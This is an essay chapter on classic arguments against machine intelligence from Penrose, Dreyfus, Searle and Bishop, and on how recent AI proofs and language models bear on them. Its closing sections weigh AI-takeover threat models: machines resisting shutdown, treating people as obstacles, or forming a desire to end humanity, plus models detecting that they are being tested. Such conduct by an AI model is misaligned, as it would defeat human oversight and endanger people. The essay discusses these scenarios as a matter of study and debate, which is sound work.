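One objection to Penrose's argument is that human reasoning may be unsound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott and others pointed out that mathematicians make mistakes. Turing had similarly observed in 1947 that a machine that must never be wrong cannot also be intelligent. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that what matters is what they could see in principle. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-color theorem, for instance, was wrong, but it supplied an important ingredient of the correct proof that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed in 1976. Penrose added that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would collapse.

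But a fallible program can also correct its mistakes, and people can strive for an ideal without embodying it. Penrose grants that it may seem "not unreasonable" for mathematicians to be computers even if their ideal lies beyond computation, but he asks how they could then have any access to that ideal. One answer is that they have partial access, which they gain by checking one another's work and gradually getting more of it right. A program could do that as well.

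Penrose argues against the idea of an unknowable algorithm by asking where it could have come from. Skill at advanced set theory did not help our remote ancestors, so natural selection would not have produced a special algorithm for it. He thinks it favored a general capacity for understanding, which he takes to be something other than computation. But a general capacity to reason could have evolved for hunting or gossip and later been used for mathematics, whether or not it was computation. Penrose also argues that engineers who trained a mathematical robot would know the training procedure and could work out the corresponding formal system from it, even if the finished robot was too complicated to understand. That may be so, but knowing how a robot was trained is not enough to know that everything it firmly believes is true.

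*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a subtler argument. The philosopher Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considered it more interesting than the first and said that most readers had ignored it. In outline:

1. Suppose that some formal system F contains every method of proof open to people. Penrose abbreviates this as "I am F".
2. Our methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. If I am F, then F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", is sound too.
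3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just derived that sentence from the assumption that I am F, and F′ should be able to do the same.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

The argument doesn't require anyone to know which system they are, so it avoids the reply that our algorithm is unknowable. But it does require people to be certain that their own methods are sound. Chalmers and McCullough objected that this certainty alone leads to a contradiction for any reasoner, computer or not. A contradiction shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one, so a critic can keep step 1 and reject the certainty in step 2.

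Penrose answers that the trouble comes from letting reasoners make claims of every kind. He restricts them to statements that a particular computation never halts, which he calls P-sentences. Goldbach's conjecture is one, because it amounts to the claim that a computer searching for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will search forever. Penrose then imagines a reasoner that always gets P-sentences right and can believe this about itself without contradiction. The example is coherent, but no computer could be that reasoner. Penrose also stipulates that the reasoner never errs, which is not guaranteed for real mathematicians.

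Penrose complained that some people hold computationalism with "almost religious fervour" and so assume that his argument must contain a flaw. That does not explain the criticism from the logician Solomon Feferman, whose standpoint Penrose himself describes as non-computational. Feferman found several technical errors in Penrose's book, most of which Penrose accepted as slips that did not affect the argument. Feferman also suggested that Penrose's efforts might be largely wasted.

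### Physics that no computer can follow

Penrose believes that the brain obeys physical laws. If it does something beyond computation, some physical law must be beyond computation too, meaning that no program could work out all its consequences. He expects to find this law in a future theory that joins quantum physics, which describes very small things, to the classical physics of everyday objects. With the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed a model in which the relevant events take place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. The philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland attacked the model. In their reply, Penrose handled the logic and physics and Hameroff the biology.

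In 1996 Penrose conceded that he was at a disadvantage because "this theory has yet to be discovered". He says he has other reasons to expect new physics in the brain. But the claim that this physics defies computation depends heavily on the Gödel argument, so it cannot do much to support that argument. In a 2024 conversation, which the Foundational Questions Institute posted in November 2026 as *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, he again explained why he thinks consciousness goes beyond computable physics.

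### The AI proofs of 2026

Between November 20 and December 4, 2026, AI systems produced or helped produce proofs on three famous mathematical problems. Each proof has a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how prime numbers are spread out. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is off by only 38,262. The hypothesis guarantees a limit on such errors however far one counts. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the company's language model Claude. In his account, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026), Alpöge steered the work toward the right setting. Claude then supplied the decisive step, a long chain of "theta lifts", which convert functions with one kind of symmetry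 into functions with another. Near the end, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me". In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but found a lesser result along the way.

Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already reported a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so the statement to be proved was fixed in advance. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof the day after the announcement.

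The **invariant subspace problem** is about operators, which are rules that move the points of a space in an orderly way. When a globe spins, points on its axis stay on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every well-behaved operator on a Hilbert space, a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space, has an invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. On December 2 Anthropic published a proof by Claude that the answer is no. According to CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026), Claude read an OpenAI manuscript on a weaker problem on November 5 and had a proof by November 14. Claude built an operator as the limit of operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, then showed that any such invariant subspace would lead to a contradiction. The paper is five pages long, and the version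 written for Lean, a proof-checking program, has 3,640 lines. Anthropic reports that its researchers confirmed the argument and that Lean and two other checking programs accepted the main theorems.

The **smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture** held that any smooth four-dimensional space with the basic shape of a sphere can be smoothly deformed into the ordinary sphere. On December 4 OpenAI published a disproof by an internal model. It constructs "exotic" spheres, which can be stretched and bent into the ordinary sphere, but not if every change must be smooth. MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) reports that the main paper runs to 177 pages and that a companion paper gives an independent proof. IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证* reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers the central claim, that the conjecture is false, by a different route from the papers.

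None of this refutes Lucas. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that Mathlib rests on three axioms. One treats logically equivalent statements as equal, one allows a choice from any non-empty collection, and one governs the grouping of equivalent objects. Together with Lean's rules, these axioms make up a formal system. If the system is consistent, it has its own Gödel sentence, which the system cannot prove. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to one of Penrose's P-sentences, but it turned out to be provable in this system. A defender of Lucas can accept all three results and point out that Lucas expected machines to be better than people at nearly everything else.

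Nearly everything that mathematicians have proved follows from a few standard axioms, so if people have a power that no formal system can match, they almost never need it to do mathematics.

Claude also makes Putnam's suggestion easier to take seriously. Like any language model, it sometimes says false things and contradicts itself, so the full set of its statements is inconsistent and Gödel's theorem places no limit on it. Lucas thought that an inconsistent machine would assert anything, and so would be a hopeless model of a mind. But Claude is inconsistent in the way that people are, and it can still do mathematics, with Lean filtering out the bad proofs.

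The results count heavily against a looser belief that many people took from Penrose. Plus Magazine summarized his 1994 claim as being that mathematicians reach some conclusions by a mysterious process of insight that no step-by-step recipe can reproduce. Checking a proof is mechanical, but nobody finds a hard proof by trying every possibility. A text of just 1,000 characters drawn from 50 symbols has

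50¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁶⁹⁹

possible versions, so any system that finds a five-page proof must have some good way of telling which ideas are promising. In people, we call that insight.

Skeptics have offered several reasons to discount AI mathematics. In July, an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg as saying that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing", because machines are good at checking large numbers of candidates. His objection was reasonable for that result, but it does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis or to the claim that Claude's operator has no invariant subspace, which both needed a proof.

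Deutschlandfunk's *Peter Scholze will Lösung mathematischer Probleme nicht der KI überlassen* (2026) reports that Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, objected in October that AI had answered questions without developing any new theory. Building a theory might be a better test of insight than solving a problem someone else has posed. But Ciprian Manolescu, a Stanford topologist whose work the Poincaré proof partly uses, said the proof contains new ideas, according to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026). Human help is a better reason for caution in the Riemann case, since Alpöge chose the direction. But Alpöge does not yet understand all the arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and so cannot have supplied all the insight.

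In 1996, Penrose did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could hold an easy, intelligent-sounding conversation, and he expected sensitive questioning to expose most machines that lacked real understanding. Language models now converse fluently about mathematics and many other subjects. In a video interview from 2025 or earlier, which TubeGraph summarizes, Penrose suggests calling the technology "artificial cleverness" and compares it to students who repeat what they have learned without understanding it. That comparison does not fit well with models producing proofs that nobody had found before.

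In *The Erdos Unit Distance Problem and Penrose "Understanding"*, the blogger ejhong guessed in May 2026 that such results would not change Penrose's mind, and quoted an AI model's suggestion that the part of thought beyond computation may turn out to be very small. Penrose could retreat to that position without contradicting himself. But if machines can do research mathematics without this part of thought, that position gives little reason to think they need it for the engineering, strategy and persuasion in the first step of Carlsmith's argument.

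## Can human skill and common sense be written as a program?

While Penrose looked for the limits of machines in advanced mathematics, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT and later at Berkeley, looked for them in things children do easily, such as following a story or recognizing a face. Dreyfus's argument matters more to the dispute about AI risk than Lucas's does, because a machine could hardly plan or persuade without common sense.

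Dreyfus's brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization in California. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Dreyfus through Stuart to evaluate the AI research that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led there, and published Dreyfus's hostile report over Newell and Simon's objections. The report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

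### Early success, then trouble

Dreyfus found much the same pattern in four areas of research:

- **Games:** Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion. But in October 1960 a chess program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.
- **Problem solving:** The same three men's Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic. In 1960 the designer of a geometry program wrote that hardly any expert doubted machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. They weren't.
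- **Translation:** Programmers soon built dictionaries that converted a text piece by piece. Five government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years without getting good automatic translation.
- **Pattern recognition:** Some programs could read hand-printed letters, but people usually had to tell them which features to look for.

Dreyfus compared researchers who called this progress to a man who climbs a tree and claims to be getting closer to the moon. The programs were only a few years old and ran on very limited computers, so their failures, like Simon's failed chess prediction, were better evidence about how long the work would take than about any permanent limit.

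Hubert Dreyfus argued that people have three abilities that digital computers lack. They can take account of things without attending to them, the way a chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece. They can tell what is essential in a problem. And they can leave a meaning vague until they need to make it more precise. A child in a crowd and a scientist at a bomb test understand "stand near me" differently, and neither needs to be given a distance in feet.

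Dreyfus then divided intelligent activities into four kinds and said how far digital computers could go with each.

| Kind of activity | Examples | Dreyfus's forecast in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Success | Success |
| Everyday and informal | Riddles, real translation, recognizing distorted patterns | No success | Programs that learn from examples now do all of these |
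| Simple and formal | Tic-tac-toe, checkers | Success | Success; researchers solved checkers completely in 2007 |
| Complex and formal | Chess, Go | Little success | Programs beat the world chess champion in 1997 and a top Go player in 2016 |

### The box in the pen

Dreyfus borrowed his best example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a researcher on machine translation. A boy named John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A translator has to know whether "pen" means a writing tool or a playpen. Readers see the answer at once, but it is surprisingly hard to write down how:

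1. Start with a rule that a thing must be smaller than whatever it is in. Toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens, so this must be a playpen.
2. The program now needs the size of everything, and sizes vary. A toy box from a dollhouse might be an inch long, and a stationery shop might hang a six-foot pen over its door.
3. So add a rule that if the story mentions a dollhouse, the program should use dollhouse sizes. But John may only have walked past the dollhouse on his way to the playpen.
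4. The first rule is also false for some uses of "in". A flower in a vase may be taller than the vase, and a crack in a cup isn't inside the cup at all.
5. Each repair needs exceptions, and the program needs a further rule to decide which of its rules apply to this story. That rule will have exceptions too.

Bar-Hillel called the idea of giving a computer a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical". Dreyfus added that even if a computer could store all the facts, it could not search through them for the few that mattered. People don't seem to search through facts this way. A reader of the story never thinks of the six-foot pen, so doesn't have to rule it out.

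AI researchers met a related difficulty, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. When a robot moves a box, the box's position changes but its color does not, and neither does almost anything else. A program that states separately what each action leaves alone needs roughly

100 actions × 1,000 properties = 100,000 statements

even for a small world. Logicians later found compact ways to say that things stay as they are unless something changes them. But this does not tell a program which of the possible changes are worth thinking about. Philosophers often use "frame problem" for this harder question, which Dreyfus called the problem of relevance.

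### Four assumptions

In the 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus asked why researchers were still so confident. He identified four assumptions and argued that AI needed at least one of them to be true:

- **Biological:** The brain works with on/off signals, as a digital computer does. Dreyfus replied that the timing of nerve impulses also matters and varies continuously. Few researchers still held this assumption by then.
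- **Psychological:** The mind applies formal rules to pieces of information, even if we don't notice it doing so. Dreyfus thought that researchers had simply assumed these hidden rules.
- **Epistemological:** Formal rules can capture everything people know, whether or not people use such rules themselves. Dreyfus replied that much of what people know is skill, which they cannot state.
- **Ontological:** The world consists of separate facts, each of which a program can represent on its own. Dreyfus replied that what counts as a fact depends on the situation. In some societies, for example, giving back an identical present immediately is an insult, while giving a different one later is good manners.

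The biological and psychological assumptions are about people, so an engineer can reject both and still build a machine that works another way. The other two mattered to anyone who planned to type in the world's facts one by one. Dreyfus was wrong that AI needs any of the four in the form his opponents gave them, because a program that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to state the facts first.

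### How people become skilled

Dreyfus took much of his view from the philosophers Martin Heidegger, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Ludwig Wittgenstein. For years he had no good answer to people who said that skills must themselves be rules, stored where we cannot see them. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, credits his brother with supplying one. Stuart described how a person learns chess:

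1. A beginner follows strict rules about things anyone can recognize, such as the value of each piece.
2. With some experience, the player starts to see features that depend on the whole position, such as weakness on the king's side.
3. A competent player chooses a goal and looks for whatever bears on it.
4. A proficient player sees almost immediately where the position is heading, but still has to work out what to do.
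5. An expert usually just sees the right move, and then checks it.

The brothers saw no reason to think that people at the last stage still use the beginner's rules. Dreyfus pointed out that people who learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels do not go on using invisible ones.

He thought everyone is an expert at everyday life in this sense. Someone who walks into a familiar kind of room ignores the dust, unless they are a janitor, and ignores the windows unless the room is hot. They know what matters because they have a body that gets hot, needs they are trying to meet, and years of practice with rooms.

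This describes expertise well, but how a skill feels is poor evidence of how it works. The AI researcher Seymour Papert observed that a clear blue sky looks smooth even though the retina detects it with separate cells.

### Papert's reply

Papert (1968) answered Dreyfus at length and with open contempt in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He wrote that his Aunt Agatha shared Dreyfus's conclusions and expressed them just as well.

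Papert accused Dreyfus of the "superhuman human fallacy", which means expecting machines to do more than people can. Dreyfus had argued that a computer betting on horses could never consider everything that might matter, such as whether a horse was allergic to goldenrod or its jockey had just quarreled with the owner, and that if it ignored some of these things, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that any human bettor will also sometimes do worse than another intelligent person.

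He also accused Dreyfus of treating his own failure to imagine a method as proof that there was none. Dreyfus had argued that a computer could not work out words from their context, because the context is made of words that it must work out too. Papert answered with two equations:

x + y = 101
x − y = 99

Each unknown depends on the other, but adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. He was right that this kind of circular dependence doesn't have to stop a computer. Language models now get around it by repeatedly adjusting how they represent a word based on the words before it.

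Dreyfus also had trouble with quantities. He wrote that a checkers program could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves ahead. Papert pointed out that even with only five choices at each move, that means

5²⁰ ≈ 95 trillion

sequences, which would take about three years at a million per second. Papert complained that Dreyfus never asked whether a computer a thousand or a million times larger might do better, and this turned out to be his most important criticism.

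### The chess game of 1967

Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game alongside the claim from his 1965 report that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction.

Dreyfus was right about that sentence. But he had also written that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do, and that efforts to improve chess programs would eventually reach a fundamental limit. Papert pointed out that if Mac Hack was not a significant advance, then the limit lay beyond the ability of most human players, and researchers had little reason to worry about it. If it was a significant advance, Dreyfus's way of locating the limit did not work. Deep Blue's victory thirty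 years later settled the question about chess, though Dreyfus could still say that it did not play as people do.

The game pleased Dreyfus's opponents, who had already made life unpleasant for him. He recalled that AI researchers at MIT "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, rejected Dreyfus's views but made a point of eating with him. Simon resented seeing RAND's name on "that garbage". Dreyfus had provoked some of this by writing in his report that continued optimism bordered on self-delusion and by suggesting that Simon had misled people about his chess program.

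Some later exchanges were calmer. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, called the Dreyfus brothers' history of the field approximately correct, but complained that it left out his 1958 plan for programs with common sense. The plan had looked so difficult that he always thought AI would probably be hard.

### Forty years of typing in common sense

Papert believed that intelligence comes from knowledge, so an intelligent program would need more knowledge than one programmer could possibly supply. In 1984 the American researcher Douglas Lenat began a serious attempt to provide it. His project, Cyc, employed people to write down facts so obvious that encyclopedias leave them out, such as the fact that if George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is there too.

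Lenat understood how hard it was to write common sense into a program. He gave the example "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Most readers take "it" to mean the dog, but if the second sentence were "She smashed it," they would take it to mean the window. Dreyfus thought that readers work this out by imagining themselves in front of the shop window. He predicted that Cyc would fail because every added fact would make the relevant ones harder to find, whereas a person who knows more about a subject usually finds it easier to recall what matters. Lenat planned to add knowledge about when to use the rest of Cyc's knowledge. Dreyfus answered that this would only give the program more to search.

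Lenat gave Cyc a 60% chance of success. When he died in 2023, the project was almost forty years old and had not produced a machine with general common sense. Other large efforts also disappointed. In 1992, Japan's government ended a ten-year program to build intelligent computers that had produced little. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. By 1982 he was calling it one of the hardest problems in science.

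Programs with hand-written rules remained useful for narrow jobs, but Dreyfus predicted that they would fail at common sense and gave a good account of why. This is his best claim to have been right, though he admitted in 1992 that nobody had proved the approach impossible.

### A "deserved chance to fail"

By then a rival approach had revived. In a 1988 essay, Dreyfus and Dreyfus distinguished researchers who wanted computers to manipulate symbols by logic from those who wanted to simulate the interactions of neurons and let the machine learn. The second approach uses neural networks, which contain many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Programmers show a network examples, and a procedure adjusts the strengths until the network gives the right answers.

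Dreyfus welcomed these networks because they suggested that a system could become skilled without a theory of what it was doing. One of them, NETtalk, learned to read English text aloud. Researchers trained it several times from different random starting points and found no consistent set of features that it used to get the pronunciations right.

Still, Dreyfus did not expect neural networks to produce human-like intelligence. He told a story about an army project that trained a network to spot tanks among trees. It did very well on the original photographs but failed on new ones. The pictures with tanks were from a sunny day and the ones without were from a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognize shadows. The story may be a legend, but networks do make this kind of mistake. Dreyfus concluded that a network will generalize from its examples as we want only if it already shares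 our sense of what matters.

Keeping statistics on what had mattered before would not solve the problem, he thought, because a feature may matter only in combination with others. Just 40 yes-or-no features have

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

combinations. He was more hopeful about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards and costs that follow. One such program had played hundreds of thousands of games of backgammon against itself and reached the level of a good tournament player. But someone has to write the rule for the reward, and he doubted that anyone could write one for ordinary life. He thought neural networks were getting a "deserved chance to fail", and that substantial progress toward brain-like AI was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future.

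That forecast was badly wrong. Later networks had billions of connections and learned from a large share of everything people have written. They did not need to count every combination of features, because training adjusted them to respond to the useful ones. Dreyfus had named the limited size of computers as one obstacle, but he did not foresee how much removing it would achieve.

### Do learning machines refute Dreyfus?

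Language models run on digital computers, so they refute Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 claim that everyday language was beyond such computers and that progress would require an entirely different sort of machine. By 1992 he had narrowed the claim to programs built from explicit facts and rules, and he no longer counted a simulated neural network as one of those, even though it runs on the same hardware. The narrower claim has held up well. A language model can handle Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen" without having been given a rule about boxes and pens.

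So the surviving argument is a practical objection to hand-written rules, and engineers have since turned to another method. In 2007 Dreyfus said of his old opponents, "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up." That was a fair comment on hand-written rules. Some of his sympathizers think he conceded too much to neural networks. Sharkey complains of an "excessive receptivity" to them and thinks the approach reduces intelligence to electrical events.

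Dreyfus's claim that understanding requires a body has held up less well. Lenat's supporters had cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille but learned a great deal from books that people read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had a body, feelings and practice in dealing with people, and that she may have needed these to understand the books. That was a good answer about Madeleine, but it doesn't apply to a language model that has learned only from text. Such a model probably gets its sense of relevance from writers who had bodies, as a follower of Dreyfus could argue, but that means it doesn't need a body of its own.

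In 2024 some writers on AI revived his later criticism and applied it to systems that predict from data, which they said emulate understanding rather than have it. This leaves open whether the emulation is good enough to do the same tasks.

Dreyfus's view fits robots better. A robot in a kitchen has to judge how hard to grip an egg and what it can reach without knocking something over, and written text contains little information about either. Robots have improved more slowly than language models, as he might have expected, but they also have far less data to learn from. Engineers increasingly train them by demonstration and by trial and error, which is roughly how Dreyfus thought people acquire skills.

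## Does a machine need to understand or be conscious to be dangerous?

Dreyfus expected computers to fail at everyday language. John Searle, another philosopher at Berkeley, argued that even if they succeeded, they would understand nothing. Decades later he extended this argument to the dispute over AI risk, concluding that such machines could not turn against us.

### The Chinese room

Searle was responding to Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose program answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Most readers will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although that isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could give the same answer because its programmers had supplied a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers thought that the program literally understood the story. Searle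 called this view "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", the view that computers are a tool for studying the mind.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, tested strong AI by imagining that he did the computer's work himself:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. To him it is just squiggles.
2. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by their shapes.
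3. They pass in a third batch, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back.
4. Unknown to Searle, the people outside call the three batches the script, the story and the questions. They call the rules the program and the symbols he hands back the answers.
5. The programmers get so good at writing rules, and Searle at following them, that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's.
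6. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

A computer running the same program has nothing that Searle lacks, so he concluded that it wouldn't understand Chinese either. The computer scientist Mark Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, states the argument formally:

- Programs are formal, meaning that they handle symbols by shape alone (syntax).
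- Minds have content, meaning that thoughts are about things (semantics).
- Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
- Therefore programs are not minds.

Searle's story of the room is meant to show that syntax, and therefore running the right program, is not enough for understanding. He assumes that the room performs perfectly, so his argument does not deny the possibility claim. He also accepted that machines can think, since he regarded people as thinking machines. He thought that understanding depends on what brains physically do, and that an artificial nervous system, or a Martian made of different stuff, might also understand.

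### Does anything in the room understand Chinese?

Searle presented the argument to AI researchers before he published it, and they disagreed about what was wrong with it. At Berkeley, some said Searle is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head, outside the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. He added that a stomach also processes information in some sense, but nobody thinks it understands anything.

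This assumes that nothing inside Searle could understand what Searle does not. But one computer can run a simulation of another, and the simulated computer may be able to open files that the real one cannot. Searle considered whether a second mind might exist inside him in this way. He replied that the Chinese part of him would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". His opponents deny this, so he needed a further argument for it.

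The story also makes the program seem much simpler than it would be. A large language model can need about a trillion arithmetic operations to produce one word. Someone doing one operation per second by hand would take

10¹² seconds ≈ 32,000 years

to produce that word. It seems obvious that a man with a rulebook and some paper doesn't amount to a Chinese speaker, but few of us have any reliable intuitions about a process like this one.

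Researchers at Yale proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, to connect its symbols to real things. Searle replied that, without knowing it, he might be receiving some symbols from a camera and handing back others that moved the robot's legs. He pointed out that anyone who makes this proposal has given up the claim that handling symbols is enough for understanding.

Others suggested a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thought neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because they would copy only the pattern of the brain's activity and not its power to produce understanding. But he never identified that power. The Splintered Mind's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*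 (2026) similarly complains that philosophers who hold views like Searle's today don't always make clear which property of animals matters or why.

Some researchers also repeated Turing's reply to Jefferson, that we can judge whether other people think only by their behavior. Searle answered that he was asking what we mean when we say that other people understand, not how we know that they do.

### Searle's review of *Superintelligence*

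In October 2014 Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes the main passages. Searle accepted that it doesn't matter whether a computer is conscious if it can fly a plane or win at chess. But he thought that fear of a superintelligence with malicious motives makes sense only if those motives are real, and that real motives require consciousness. He concluded that there was no real danger of superintelligent computers killing us "all by themselves", although a person could easily program robots to kill.

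Searle also argued that computers lack minds because computation itself depends on an observer. In his view, a pocket calculator adds only because people interpret its workings as addition. New Savanna (2017) quotes and criticizes this part of the review. Even if Searle was right, a computer's physical effects don't depend on how anyone interprets them. An autopilot, for example, turns the plane whether or not anyone regards what it does as computing.

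Searle's argument needs two premises: that a dangerous superintelligence must be malicious, and that malice requires consciousness. AI safety advocates attacked both. Bostrom had written in a footnote that whether a machine could have "true intentionality" (the property of being about something) seemed irrelevant to his book. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found, points out in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that Searle's review ignores this. MIRI's reply compares the machines Bostrom feared to a chess computer that arranges the physical world instead of pieces on a board. Such a machine might treat people as obstacles or raw materials without hating them.

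MIRI's best real example is a 2012 accident at Knight Capital, a trading firm, where defective code made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million. The accident is good evidence against the premise that harm requires malice. However, Knight's software did not try to stop anyone from turning it off, whereas the machines in Carlsmith's argument might.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, accepts the Chinese room for the sake of argument and attacks the other premise:

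1. Searle has admitted that a program might in principle duplicate all the outward behavior of a human brain.
2. The duplicate would contain structures that do the work of beliefs and desires. Häggström calls them "z-beliefs" and "z-desires", where the z stands for "zombie".
3. A person can come to desire the end of humanity.
4. So the duplicate can form a z-desire for the end of humanity, and will act on it just as the person would.

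I find no gap in this that would help Searle.

Searle could avoid this conclusion only by withdrawing his admission about behavior, and the Chinese room argument gives him no grounds for doing so. But Häggström shows only that a machine without consciousness could be dangerous, not that one is likely to be.

### Bishop's stronger claim

Bishop agrees with Searle about understanding and adds an argument of his own about consciousness, which he calls "Dancing with Pixies":

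1. Suppose that a program produces an experience when it runs, and that we know in advance every input it will receive. The run is then a fixed list of states.
2. A simple counter that ticks 0, 1, 2 and so on also goes through a list of states. We can pair each tick with one state of the program.
3. Under that pairing, the counter goes through the same run. Putnam had argued that even a rock could do so.
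4. So if the program's run produces an experience, the counter and the rock have it too. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that no program produces experience.

An obvious objection is that the program would have acted differently given different inputs, while the counter would have kept ticking. Bishop has argued that such unrealized possibilities cannot affect experience. But they matter greatly to danger, because a machine that adjusts to what people do can outmaneuver them, which a counter cannot do.

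Bishop thinks a machine without sensation would lack the "intentional pull" that drives truly autonomous behavior. Unlike Searle in 1980, he also denies that machines can match people's general ability to solve problems. If he is right, the first step of Carlsmith's argument fails, but his claim doesn't follow from the Chinese room, because that thought experiment assumes perfect performance. Bishop's evidence came mostly from products of the time. Apple's Siri had misunderstood a request to put "a liter of books" on a shopping list, and conversations with Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce had for years averaged no more than 23 turns. A single language model can now hold a long conversation, write software and prove theorems, so this evidence no longer supports him.

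### What it means for a chess engine to "want" to win

Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" to describe behavior. *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that a machine wants something in this sense if it reliably steers toward it, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes a passage in which they apply the word to Stockfish, a chess engine, because it defends its pieces, lays traps and wins.

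Häggström describes how a chess program can acquire an aim that nobody gave it. Like Samuel's checkers program, it learns from past games how much to value different positions. It may come to value having both rooks on the c-file and start moving them there, which serves its original aim of winning. Doomers expect a superintelligence to acquire aims such as gaining resources in much the same way.

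*The Road to Wanting*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this kind of wanting in simpler systems. A thermostat keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever. In 1915 the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described a wasp that left a cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she checked inside. Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away forty times, and each time the wasp dragged it back and checked the burrow again. In another colony, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Yudkowsky and Soares think that evolution often favors flexible behavior because it works against more kinds of obstacles, and that training an AI to succeed will favor it for the same reason.

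*Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that a machine could be dangerous without being conscious. It distinguishes the muscle contractions of a sneeze from the way a sneeze feels, and argues that thinking could likewise happen without the feeling of thinking. Its best guess is that a superintelligence would kill everyone without experiencing anything. Hinton also warns of disaster, but in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, he says that today's models are already conscious, partly because researchers describe them as "aware" that they are being tested. That is weak evidence, since a program could detect a test without experiencing anything. Still, the disagreement shows that fear of an AI disaster doesn't depend on a particular view of machine consciousness.

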